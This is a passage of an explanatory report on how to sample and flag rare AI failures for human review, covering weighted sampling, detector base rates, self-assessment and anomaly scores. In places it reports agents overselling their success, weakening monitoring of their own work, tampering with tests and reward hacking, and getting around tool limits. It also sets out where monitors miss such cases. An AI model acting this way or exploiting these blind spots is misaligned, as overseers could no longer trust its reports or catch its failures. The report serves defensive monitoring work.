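The same strata increased the number of checks needed to estimate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. On the Robust collection, estimating kappa for Qwen's judgments took 950 checks with simple random sampling and 1,655 with two strata. The stratified estimate was also less accurate, at 0.148 against a true value of 0.211. Merlo and colleagues attribute the extra checks to the uneven sizes of the strata. The models had marked over 85% of the pairs as irrelevant, and the formula for kappa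 requires a substantial number of checks in every stratum.

A judge looking for serious failures would pass nearly every output, so the strata would be far more lopsided. The stopping rule would also fail, because a run of clean reviews has an estimated variance of zero, which would make the estimated margin of error zero after only a handful of conversations.

### Weighting individual outputs

Strata give every output in a group the same chance of selection, but a team can also set the chance for each output separately. It could, for example, make the chance rise with the screening score. Let $\pi_i$ be the inclusion probability of output $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the output is a serious failure and 0 otherwise. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, divides each finding by its inclusion probability:

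$$\hat F = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Each failure contributes exactly 1 on average, because its weight makes up for the samples in which it is missing. The stratified estimate is the special case in which $\pi_i$ equals $n_h/N_h$ for every output in stratum $h$.

Without this correction, results from a targeted sample describe only that sample. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of psychological risk in chatbot conversations, had a person check a model's labels on 644 responses, selected to include enough rare risks. The person and the model agreed on 92.4% of 2,959 yes-or-no labels. The study presents this as agreement under targeted sampling, not as the labels' general accuracy. Overall agreement could well be higher if clear cases without risk are easier to label and more common in practice.

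#### One failure can swing the estimate

In the assistant example with equal allocation, each conversation outside the top 10,000 has a 1 in 9,990 chance of selection. If the reviewers find a single failure there, the estimate jumps from about 80 to about 10,000. This happens in roughly one sample in 500. The estimates from the other 499 average 80, and the average over all samples is 100, which is the correct value.

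The variance formula shows where the trouble comes from. If the team selects outputs independently of one another,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat F) = \sum_{\text{all failures } i} \frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The 80 failures at the top each have a 1 in 10 chance of selection and add 9 to the variance of the estimate, or 720 in total. The other 20, which the score missed, add almost 10,000 each, or about 200,000 in total, which is more than 99% of the variance. Reading more of the top 10,000 therefore finds more failures but barely reduces the variance.

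Sharper weights make the estimate swing more. If a conversation's very low score gives it a 1 in 500,000 chance of selection, and it is drawn and turns out to be a failure, it adds 500,000 to the estimate. A team can limit this by setting a minimum chance of selection, for example by drawing half of its 2,000 conversations uniformly and the other half by score. Every conversation then has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance, and no single failure can add more than 10,000. However, the uniform half will find almost no failures.

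Another remedy is to cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but too low on average. Discarding the odd result as a fluke is worse, because the estimate then leaves out the failures that the score misses. If such a failure turns up, the team should probably report the wide uncertainty range and look for similar conversations straight away.

### Monetary unit sampling

Auditors have long used a form of weighted selection that gives every dollar, rather than every invoice, the same chance of selection. Suppose a company's invoices total \$10 million and the auditor wants 100 selections. The auditor lists the invoices with a running total, picks a random dollar from the first \$100,000, and selects the invoices containing that dollar and every 100,000th dollar after it. An invoice for \$20,000 has a 1 in 5 chance of selection, and any invoice of \$100,000 or more is certain to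 be selected.

If the \$20,000 invoice is overstated by \$5,000, or 25%, the auditor applies that share to the whole \$100,000 interval and estimates an error of \$25,000. Dividing the \$5,000 by the invoice's 1 in 5 chance of selection gives the same answer. If the auditor finds no errors, the rule of three, applied to dollars, gives 95% confidence that the total overstatement is at most three intervals, or \$300,000.

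The method is good at finding overstatement because an invoice can't be overstated by much unless its recorded amount is large. It is poor at finding understatement. An invoice recorded at \$100 that should read \$50,000 has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and an invoice missing from the books has none. A company would have the same problem if it chose records of its payment agent's work by the amount of money moved. It would often check large transfers, but never a task in which the agent moved no money and leaked a customer's address.

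### Importance sampling

Statisticians who estimate rare events by simulation have their own name for weighted selection, *importance sampling*. They draw cases from a distribution $q$ that favours the event of interest, in place of the ordinary distribution $p$, and multiply each result by $p/q$ to undo the distortion. For $n$ independent draws, with $z(x)$ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

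$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The ideal $q$ would draw only failures, each in proportion to its ordinary probability. Every draw would then give the same value, so the estimate would have no variance. Constructing this $q$ requires already knowing which outputs are failures, so in practice practitioners use a score instead.

The method can also cover outputs that a model has not yet produced. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to answer a given query harmfully by drawing responses from a less safe model and reweighting them. Even tiny probabilities matter at scale, since a company that handles a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, should expect one harmful output a day. It is difficult to build a less safe model that fails in the same ways as the real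 one. If the less safe model rarely produces one of the real model's kinds of failure, the estimate will usually miss it.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) compared several designs on six datasets, with classifier error rates from 0.44% to 19%. They first divide the cases into strata and allocate the labels proportionally, because they consider Neyman allocation infeasible without labelled data. They then sample within each stratum, favouring cases where the classifier's uncertainty or a similar score is higher.

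The table shows efficiency relative to random sampling. A value of 2 means half the mean squared error of random sampling, which would need twice as many labels to match that accuracy. The datasets cover tumour diagnosis, handwritten digits (Digits and MNIST), credit defaults, photographs (CIFAR10) and a company's private data.

| Dataset | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
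| MNIST | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Digits | 40 | not given | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Digits | 80 | not given | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR10 | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR10 | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Private data | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private data | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

Importance sampling did best where errors were rare and the score was informative. On MNIST, where the classifier made mistakes on about 1% of images, the combined method performed as well as random sampling with nearly nine times as many labels. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the score was a poor guide to the classifier's errors, but adding strata removed this disadvantage.

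Importance sampling alone beat the combined method in three rows, but the evidence is thin. On CIFAR10 and the private data, the differences are well within the margin of error. The gap on Digits is larger, but an appendix to the same paper lists importance sampling's efficiency there as 1.65 instead of 3.44, which would reverse the order. The paper also has a theorem on when the combined method wins, but one step of the proof holds only if importance sampling spreads its draws across the strata in proportion to their sizes, so the experiments are the better guide. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also tested an adaptive version of importance sampling, which updates the weights as labels come in. It reached an efficiency of 10.31 on MNIST with 100 labels.

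Liu and colleagues had less success weighting individual questions. The established method they adapted to language models did not beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. The smaller model that set the weights was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the larger model. Those questions were unlikely to be selected, so they received huge weights when they were.

For serious failures, the combined method can also assign too few reviews to the highest-scoring conversations. If the assistant's strata were the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations and the rest, proportional allocation would give the first stratum only two reviews, however well the team weighted conversations within it. A team that allocates proportionally should stratify on something other than the score, such as language or date, and use the score in the weights. Even the private dataset's error rate of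 0.44% is 440 times the prevalence in the running example, so the gains might not be the same size for the assistant.

### Measuring prevalence at Pinterest

The daily measurements that Dobi and colleagues describe at Pinterest, of the share of views that go to violating posts, show weighted sampling at full scale. A post's weight depends on its number of views $C$ and on a risk score $s$ from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules:

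$$w = C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon).$$

The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and the small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that posts with a score near zero can still be selected. With $\nu=1$ and $\gamma=0$, the system does monetary unit sampling, with views in place of dollars. A new post with no score yet gets a typical one, such as the day's median.

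The sampler needs only one pass through the day's posts. It draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 for each post, computes $-\ln(U)/w$, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. A high weight makes a small result more likely. A language model then labels the selected posts. With $Y=1$ for a violation, and $q$ for a post's chance of selection on a single draw, the estimated prevalence is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_iY_i/q_i}{\sum_i C_i/q_i}.$$

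The numerator estimates the views of violating posts and the denominator estimates all views, each up to the same constant. The same sample also provides separate estimates by country, post age or part of the app, because Pinterest stores this breakdown of views for every sampled post.

Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, adding the risk score to the weights raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with weighting by views alone. The sampler therefore helps find violations as well as estimate their prevalence. With 50,000, 100,000 and 10,000 labels a day in the three areas, Pinterest can detect changes of about 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next. These volumes are far beyond what a human team could label. If the area with 10,000 labels had only 2,000, the smallest detectable change would rise from 5% to about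 11%, other things being equal. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so an outsider can't tell how rare the violations were.

Policy experts label a reference set, and the language model has to perform well enough on it before a new measurement starts. Afterward, Pinterest renews the reference sets from time to time, in addition to the daily human checks. The model's accuracy on these sets was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy. When Pinterest replaces the risk model, it runs the estimate with both the old and the new scores. The results should agree because the inverse weights correct for whichever scores the sampler used, although worse scores widen the confidence interval.

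Dashboards also show an effective sample size, which falls when a few sampled posts carry most of the weight. If $a_i$ is the weight of post $i$ in the estimate,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

For the assistant, allocating 2,000 reviews equally gives an effective sample size of about 1,000, because the reviews at the top carry almost no weight. The formula ignores how well the score separates failures from the rest, so it understates the value of a good score.

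Larger samples reduce sampling error, but unclear policy decisions and changes in what people post often move Pinterest's daily figure more. A few heavily weighted posts can also move it sharply when violations are very rare. Pinterest keeps the sampled posts so that people can re-examine them to see whether a jump reflects a real change or a labelling mistake.

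## Reviewing what detectors flag and what looks unusual

Many teams use risk scores more simply than Pinterest does. They set a cut-off and send reviewers only the outputs that score above it. With this method they can't estimate how common failures are overall, but reviewers spend their time on the outputs that are more likely to be failures.

Teams can choose outputs for review by detector score or anomaly score. A detector score measures how closely an output resembles a known harm, while an anomaly score measures how far it is from normal traffic, whether or not anything is wrong with it. A plain request for a phishing email gets a high detector score, but its anomaly score will be low if hundreds of people ask for the same thing. An agent that repeats one failed tool call 900 times gets a high anomaly score, though it may not resemble any harm the detector covers.

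### From output to queue

The simplest detectors search for words. A classifier is trained on labelled examples and gives each output a score. A model judge reads the output together with a rubric, which is written instructions for recognising the harm.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce built such judges for 8,600 sessions with coding agents. One judge looked for agents that oversold their success, and another for agents that weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission. The team gave Claude Fable a plain description of each behaviour, some annotated transcripts and finished rubrics for other behaviours. The model drafted a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, and people rewrote it where necessary. For each session, the judge reports whether the behaviour is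 present, whether the decision was close, and whether the case is severe. A severe case is either flagrant or has serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production.

In a public dataset, the judge marked 1.9% of sessions as severe cases of evading monitoring. If it wrongly marked even 1% of innocent sessions as severe, about half of those cases would be mistakes, so the team worked hardest on avoiding false positives in that category. On Transluce's own traffic, the judge marked 0.0% of 3,671 sessions as severe, which suggests its false-positive rate is well below 1%, at least for that kind of work.

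A detector also needs the right input. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), which tests models that monitor AI agents' logs, includes an audit to confirm that one version of the logs contained every result the agent had received and that the input was not truncated. The monitors' input also labels whatever the agent wrote as untrusted, which is sensible because an agent's account of its own work could sway the monitor.

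Running a large model on every output takes a lot of compute, so many systems work in stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate model. The system was built to block harmful exchanges, but the same arrangement works for a review queue. The first stage can raise many false alarms because the second removes most of them. Its miss rate has to be low, though, because the second stage only checks what the first one flags. If each stage catches 95% of the failures that reach it, the two together catch about 90%.

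Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search through about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. The first stage worked well because this kind of failure could hardly occur without internet access, so it could search for that instead of having to recognise harm. Few other kinds of failure have a precondition that is so easy to search for.

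Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents. The AI agent that looked for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access missed a group of them. The gap was found when staff gathered transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a larger gap in coverage. For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. A detector's measured recall doesn't account for outputs that never reached it.

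### The base-rate problem

Let $r$ be the detector's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. With prevalence $p$, the yield of the queue is

$$\text{yield} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a detector for the assistant has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 serious failures and 1% of the other 9,999,900 conversations, which is about 100,000. The yield is therefore 0.09%, and reviewers who read a random sample of 2,000 flagged conversations find 1.8 failures on average.

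That is still 90 times as many as they would find by reading at random from all conversations, and their chance of finding at least one rises from 2% to about 83%. But they leave about 98 of the 100 failures unread, and they dismiss more than a thousand false alarms for every failure they find.

A yield of 10% would require a queue of 900, with the 90 failures and only 810 false alarms. That means a false-positive rate of about 0.008% (810 in 9,999,900). The table shows how the numbers change if recall stays at 90%.

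| False-positive rate | Conversations flagged | Yield | Failures found with up to 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.09% | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 18 |
| 0.019% | about 2,000 | 4.5% | 90 |
| 0.008% | about 900 | 10% | 90 |

In practice recall would not stay at 90%, because a stricter cut-off also removes some real failures.

Only a large test can show that a false-positive rate is this low. By the rule of three, a team would need about 37,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.008%. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports a classifier that caught 94.8% of queries about nuclear weapons in a preliminary test on synthetic data, with no false positives. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. All the errors were misses, so roughly three quarters of the test exchanges must have concerned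 nuclear weapons. In real use nearly all exchanges are harmless, and false alarms among them determine the length of the review queue.

### Ranking within the queue

Reviewers with time for 2,000 of 100,000 flagged conversations should start with the highest-scoring ones. How much this helps depends on the detector's recall at the stricter threshold that would flag only 2,000, where the false-positive rate is about 0.02%. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate can be a poor guide to recall at that threshold.

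Suppose detector A catches 90% of failures at a false-positive rate of 1% but only 10% at 0.02%, while detector B catches 70% at 1% and 50% at 0.02%. Detector A looks better in a report that gives recall at the 1% rate. But if reviewers read only the 2,000 highest-scoring outputs, they find about 10 failures with detector A and about 50 with detector B.

The usual summary of a detector's ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless output. A detector can have a very high AUC and still produce a queue that is useless to human reviewers. If every failure outranked exactly 99% of about 10 million harmless conversations, the AUC would be 0.99, but a reviewer who started at the top would read about 100,000 harmless conversations before reaching a failure. Researchers at Anthropic compare classifiers on a log-space version of the AUC,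 which gives more weight to low false-positive rates.

A model judge can rank outputs if it gives a number as well as a verdict. *RH-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the intended task. The judge is prompted to reason first and then give the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the user would want the transcript flagged. Judges probably give round numbers more often, which would leave thousands of conversations tied at 95. A second, more detailed judge could rank the tied conversations.

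Teams shouldn't take such percentages literally. Suppose that half of a judge's test cases were failures, and that its 99% scores were right 99% of the time. A score of 99% then multiplies the odds of failure by 99. In the running example the odds start at 1 in 100,000, so a conversation with that score has only about a 0.1% chance of being a serious failure. The scores can still be useful for ranking conversations even when their values are this far off.

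### Where detectors fail

A detector with high overall recall can still miss many cases of a particular kind. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tests detectors on coding models that take shortcuts, such as hard-coding answers or tampering with tests. One detector caught 92% of all shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%. At the same cut-off, it caught 71% when the model could edit the tests. A reviewer who trusted the overall figure would underestimate how much tampering was missing from the review queue.

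Detectors can also mistake honest failures for bad behaviour. An agent that tries hard and fails may leave a log much like a cheating agent's, full of errors and odd workarounds. *Hacking or Just Failing?* therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately and sets a target of at most 20%. Even a monitor that met this target could overwhelm a review team. If one in twenty of the 10 million outputs were an honest failure, flagging 20% of them would add 100,000 false alarms. However, on 43 problems where the tests were read-only, *HACKTRACE* reports AUCs of 0.98 or higher for telling shortcuts from honest wrong answers, even for a simple method based on word frequencies.

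The most common objection to detectors is that they find only what they were trained to find. Husain and Shankar, for example, write that a classifier favours problems it can already detect. Retraining can reinforce this bias if reviewers read only flagged outputs, because the new labels then cover only those outputs. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* compared specialised detectors on the market with general language models. The specialised detectors recognised some known jailbreaks, but sometimes caught almost none of the harmful questions that were asked directly or hidden in a simple text encoding. Asking a general model whether the question was harmful worked much better.

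General models can also look for problems that nobody has listed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends starting with a broad instruction, such as to identify any errors, and narrowing it later. It also suggests giving the judge an "other" category and asking it to explain each use. This widens the search but produces more false alarms, since almost every long agent log contains some error.

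### Self-assessment at Anthropic

The model that wrote an output can also act as its detector. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude replies with a compact assessment, which covers:

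- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request;
- what kind of harm it involves;
- how high a priority it should have for human review;
- whether Claude refused;
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence.

The method takes little computation because the server still holds the model's internal record of the conversation, known as the KV cache, and does not have to process the text again. *Prefix Probing* (2025), which reuses the cache in a similar way, reports that this cuts the computation needed for detection roughly tenfold. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026) that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run Claude.

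At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier rated high priority. 凤凰网 reports that in a comparison of four model sizes, the share flagged rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so true recall could be higher or lower. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 70% of truly harmful high-priority conversations and self-assessment flags 94% of those, or 66% of the total. Self-assessment might catch anywhere from none to all of the remaining 30%, so its true recall could be between 66% and 96%. The lower end seems more likely if the two systems miss the same kinds of harm. They may well do so, because 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned the task from assessments written by a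 stronger model and can inherit that model's gaps. The false-positive rate has the same weakness, since some conversations counted as false alarms may be real harms that the stronger classifier missed.

A flag also doesn't mean that Claude failed, because the assessment is based on whether there was a harmful request, which Claude may have refused. Reviewers looking for serious failures in Claude's outputs could set aside most refusals and begin with high-priority conversations in which Claude complied.

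A 1% false-positive rate would still produce 100,000 false alarms in the running example. Anthropic reduces the load by grouping flags. According to 凤凰网, the system sorts the day's flags by organisation every night, and accounts with several high-priority flags go to the safety team. In the version of the running example with 500,000 users and 20 conversations per user, about one innocent user in 1,000 would collect three or more false flags by chance, so the team would have about 500 accounts to check instead of 100,000 conversations.

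That calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but a crime novelist might set one off every day. Grouping also moves a single terrible conversation down the list if the user's other conversations are harmless. It is well suited to finding persistent offenders. Anthropic has used it to find a customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and a criminal group using Claude Code to automate romance scams.

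Self-assessment seems to detect harms fairly well even when they were left out of its training. According to 凤凰网, removing all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data hardly reduced the share of such cases caught. This is good evidence that detectors can find harms their examples don't cover. However, Claude already knew what fraud was from its general training, so the experiment provides little evidence about harms that nobody has described. A model that deceives its users could also lie in the assessment, and an honest model may overlook its own mistake for the same reason it made it.

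### User reactions

Sometimes only the user can tell that an output was harmful. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a person who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows without making a backup. A reviewer who read only the code might have seen nothing wrong, but the user's next message showed that the data was gone.

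Thumbs-down ratings and complaints can pick up such cases, but as Husain and Shankar note, they miss problems that users don't report. Sheahan's study at OpenAI used a subtler signal, a worsening in the user's mood. Reasoning models searched for it in past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed this. The models then assessed whether anything the assistant had done might have caused the change, quoted the evidence and grouped similar cases into themes. Their instructions did not specify which kinds of failure to expect.

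Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave. Mood is therefore a weak filter on its own. Suppose mood worsens in 10% of the assistant's conversations and serious failures are twice as common in those as in the rest. Those million conversations would then contain about 18 of the 100 failures. Reviewers who read 2,000 of those conversations at random would find 0.036 failures on average, compared with 0.02 if they sampled from all conversations.

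The doubled rate covers violations of all kinds, including minor ones, such as Sheahan's example of an assistant that ended eight messages in a row with the same offer. Serious failures might be more or less closely linked to mood than violations overall. The method's main strength is probably the diagnosis that follows the filter, since it can find types of failure that have no detector.

Sheahan tested the judges on real conversations and on others that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. The judges rated each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe), and Sheahan compared these ratings with those of human experts. GPT-5's ratings were closer to the experts' than o3's, and o3's were closer than o1's. The order was the same for F1, which combines the recall and yield of the flags:

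$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{recall} \times \text{yield}}{\text{recall} + \text{yield}}.$$

Problematic cases were more common in the test set than in real traffic, which raises F1. The detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would score 0.94 on a test set where half the cases were failures, and 0.002 on the running example. The comparison between judges is still informative because they were all scored on the same test set. In a further check, the method detected well-known differences between models from conversation text alone, such as GPT-5's tone being cooler than GPT-4o's.

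A change in mood can't reveal a failure that the user enjoys, such as the flattery from OpenAI's updated GPT-4o. The signal also works poorly when the victim is someone other than the user. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system detected the conversation only because the user's own messages expressed distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

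### Scoring what is unusual

Anomaly scores don't require examples of harm or a reaction from the user. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on computer system logs, describes the usual steps. A program divides the logs into sessions, converts each session into a form it can compare with others, and computes a score. For an assistant, a session would be one conversation or one agent task.

The simplest representation is a count, such as the number of words, tool calls or retries. If a session has $x$ tool calls, and the mean and standard deviation across all sessions are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the score can be

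$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Even if the counts followed a normal distribution, a cut-off of three standard deviations would flag about 27,000 of 10 million sessions, including both high and low values. Real counts often have a long upper tail, so the number could be higher, and 2,000 reviews would cover only the most extreme cases. Husain and Shankar warn that an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality.

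Embeddings capture content as well as size. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common anomaly score is the distance from an output's embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The choice of $k$ matters when failures resemble one another. If 60 users get the same dangerous answer from the same jailbreak, each conversation has 59 close neighbours. They all look normal with $k=10$, but the whole group stands out with $k=100$ because the 100th neighbour is outside the group.

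Clustering handles such groups more directly. The program sorts the embeddings into clusters, and reviewers read one or more examples from each, or concentrate on the smallest clusters. Suppose a team forms 2,000 clusters and reads one conversation from each. If the 60 jailbroken conversations form their own cluster, the first review finds one of them, and reading the other 59 brings the total to 60% of all serious failures. But the clusters contain 5,000 conversations on average, and if the 60 are in a cluster of that size about chemistry homework, a single review has only a 1.2% chance of picking one of them. The team has no simple way to tell in advance which will happen, because it depends on the embedding and the clustering method.

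Some harms are visible only across many outputs. Anthropic uses Clio to summarise and cluster conversations. It also uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries. This can expose a click farm, where each visit to a web page looks innocent unless it is seen alongside thousands of others. The model gets a description of known harms and an instruction to also flag anything else that is overtly harmful. People then review what it flags.

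### Why unusual is not the same as harmful

Most unusual conversations are harmless. Someone may paste in a whole novel, ask about a nearly extinct language or leave an agent running all weekend. Suppose the most unusual 1% of the assistant's conversations contain 10 of the 100 failures. That is ten times their proportional share, a respectable result for a score that doesn't measure harm. But that 1% is still 100,000 conversations, so reviewing 2,000 of them at random would find 0.2 failures on average.

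Astronomers had the same problem with sky surveys. Dan Pelleg and Andrew Moore's 2004 paper on active learning for anomalies and rare categories showed that many of the strangest objects in the Sloan Digital Sky Survey were satellite trails and spikes of light produced by the telescope. Pelleg and Moore assumed that useful anomalies are extremely rare, that they often come in tiny groups of similar cases, and that only a human expert can say which groups are useful.

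Pelleg and Moore's method starts with a mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping groups. The program takes each group in turn and picks the points that fit it worst among those assigned to it, so a tiny group gets as many turns as a huge one. If the program instead picked the points that fit the whole model worst, scattered noise could fill the entire batch. An expert labels the chosen points, the program refits the model with those labels, and the cycle repeats. In Pelleg and Moore's experiments, the method quickly found a set of a few tens of anomalies among hundreds of thousands of records.

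That is roughly 1 in 10,000, about ten times as common as serious failures in the running example. The aim was also to discover categories, which is like finding types of failure rather than every instance.

Shubhomoy Das and colleagues (2016) took up the problem of finding as many true anomalies as possible with a fixed number of labels. Their method, Active Anomaly Discovery, combines many weak anomaly scores, each of which looks at the data from a different random direction. If $z_j(x)$ is the score of case $x$ from direction $j$, the overall score is

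$$a(x) = \sum_j w_j z_j(x).$$

At first, all the weights $w_j$ are equal. The analyst looks at the case with the highest score and marks it as an anomaly or normal. The program then adjusts the weights so that confirmed anomalies score above a cut-off and dismissed cases score below it, and shows the analyst the new top case. If reviewers of the assistant kept dismissing very long translation jobs, directions that reflect length would lose weight and other kinds of unusual cases would rank higher. Across several datasets, the method was consistently among the best at finding true anomalies within the budget.

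This method is hard to start when failures are very rare. Until reviewers confirm a first failure, their feedback can only train the program to ignore harmless oddities, which narrows the search but doesn't direct it towards harmful outputs. One real failure from another source, such as a user complaint, could therefore help the method more than hundreds of dismissals.

A language model can take over some of the work of dismissing false alarms. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes LogRAG, a system in which a language model reassesses computer logs that an anomaly detector has flagged. The detector picks out cases that nobody thought to look for, and the language model removes those with an innocent explanation. However, naming particular anomalies in the prompt can sway the model's judgment of borderline logs, according to the same study.

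Tests on computer logs also show that models need information about what is normal. In *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025), small models labeled nearly every event anomalous, and larger ones such as Mistral-7B still misclassified many normal logs. Adding outside knowledge to the prompt improved the results substantially. Today's leading models are far stronger, but even they can't determine from one transcript whether 40 tool calls are normal for a particular company's agent.

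### Failures that look ordinary

Many serious failures would get a low anomaly score. For example, if an assistant recommends 50 mg of a drug when the safe dose is 5 mg, its reply is almost identical to thousands of correct ones. The length and tool use are normal, and the extra zero may barely change the embedding. A patient who trusts the answer will probably just thank the assistant, so the end of the conversation looks normal too.

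Agents also fail through actions that look ordinary. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Both actions are routine for an agent that browses the web, but the context made them wrong in these cases.

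Even a direct search for wrongdoing misses some failures. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gave a review panel the work that AI agents had submitted in 505 runs, all of which involved reward hacking. The panel saw only the submissions and cleared 33, or 6.5%. A separate automatic audit, which checked how the code ran, passed 38. Reading more of an agent's history helped expose the hacks but did not always show whether the method supported the scientific claim.

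Failures of this kind are easier to find when the judge has something to compare the output with. For the drug reply, that would be a table of safe doses, and for the web form, a list of what the agent had permission to do. Without such a reference, neither signal is likely to put the output in the queue.

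## Reviewing outputs on which models disagree or are unsure

When there is no reference answer, a second model's judgment can sometimes be used instead. If one model judge accepts the 50 mg dose and another flags it, reviewers have a reason to read a reply that looks like thousands of others. A single model's uncertainty can also be a reason for review, for example when a judge estimates a 50% chance of harm or an assistant answers the same question differently each time. In active learning, programs use both disagreement and uncertainty to choose which examples people should label.

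### Uncertainty sampling

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, introduced uncertainty sampling as a way to sort news stories by topic. The program starts with a rough classifier, which gives every unlabelled text a probability $p$ of belonging to the topic. A person labels the few texts with $p$ closest to 0.5, the program retrains the classifier, and the cycle repeats.

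A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and falls to 0.08 bits at both 0.01 and 0.99.

Lewis and Gale tested the method on 319,463 news headlines and ten topics, each covering between 0.07% and 0.5% of the headlines. The program began with three known examples of a topic and selected 996 more headlines to be labeled, four at a time. For most topics, the resulting classifier was about as good as one trained on every headline, or better. In some cases random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to do as well. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because their training procedure made poor use of very large samples.

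When the three starting examples were unrepresentative, the program took much longer to find more examples of the topic. A team looking for a previously unseen kind of failure has no starting examples.

### Query by committee

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) replaced the single classifier with a committee of several, all trained on the same labelled examples. The program looks for an input that splits the committee evenly, and a person labels it. Every member fits the labels collected so far, so members disagree only on inputs whose classification those labels don't determine. With a large committee, each new label rules out about half of the remaining candidate classifiers, which is one bit of information.

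Their simplest illustration is a game in which the learner tries to find a hidden number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it is above or below a chosen point. Ten questions that each halve the remaining interval narrow it to about a thousandth, while ten questions at random points leave it a sixth wide on average.

Vote entropy measures how evenly a committee is split. If $V(y)$ of $C$ members vote for verdict $y$, it is

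$$D_{\text{vote}} = -\sum_y \frac{V(y)}{C}\log_2\frac{V(y)}{C}.$$

Three judges who split two to one score 0.92 bits, and three who agree score zero. If the members give probabilities instead of votes, a program can measure how far each member's probabilities $P_c$ are from the committee's average $\bar P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\sum_y P_c(y)\log_2\frac{P_c(y)}{\bar P(y)}.$$

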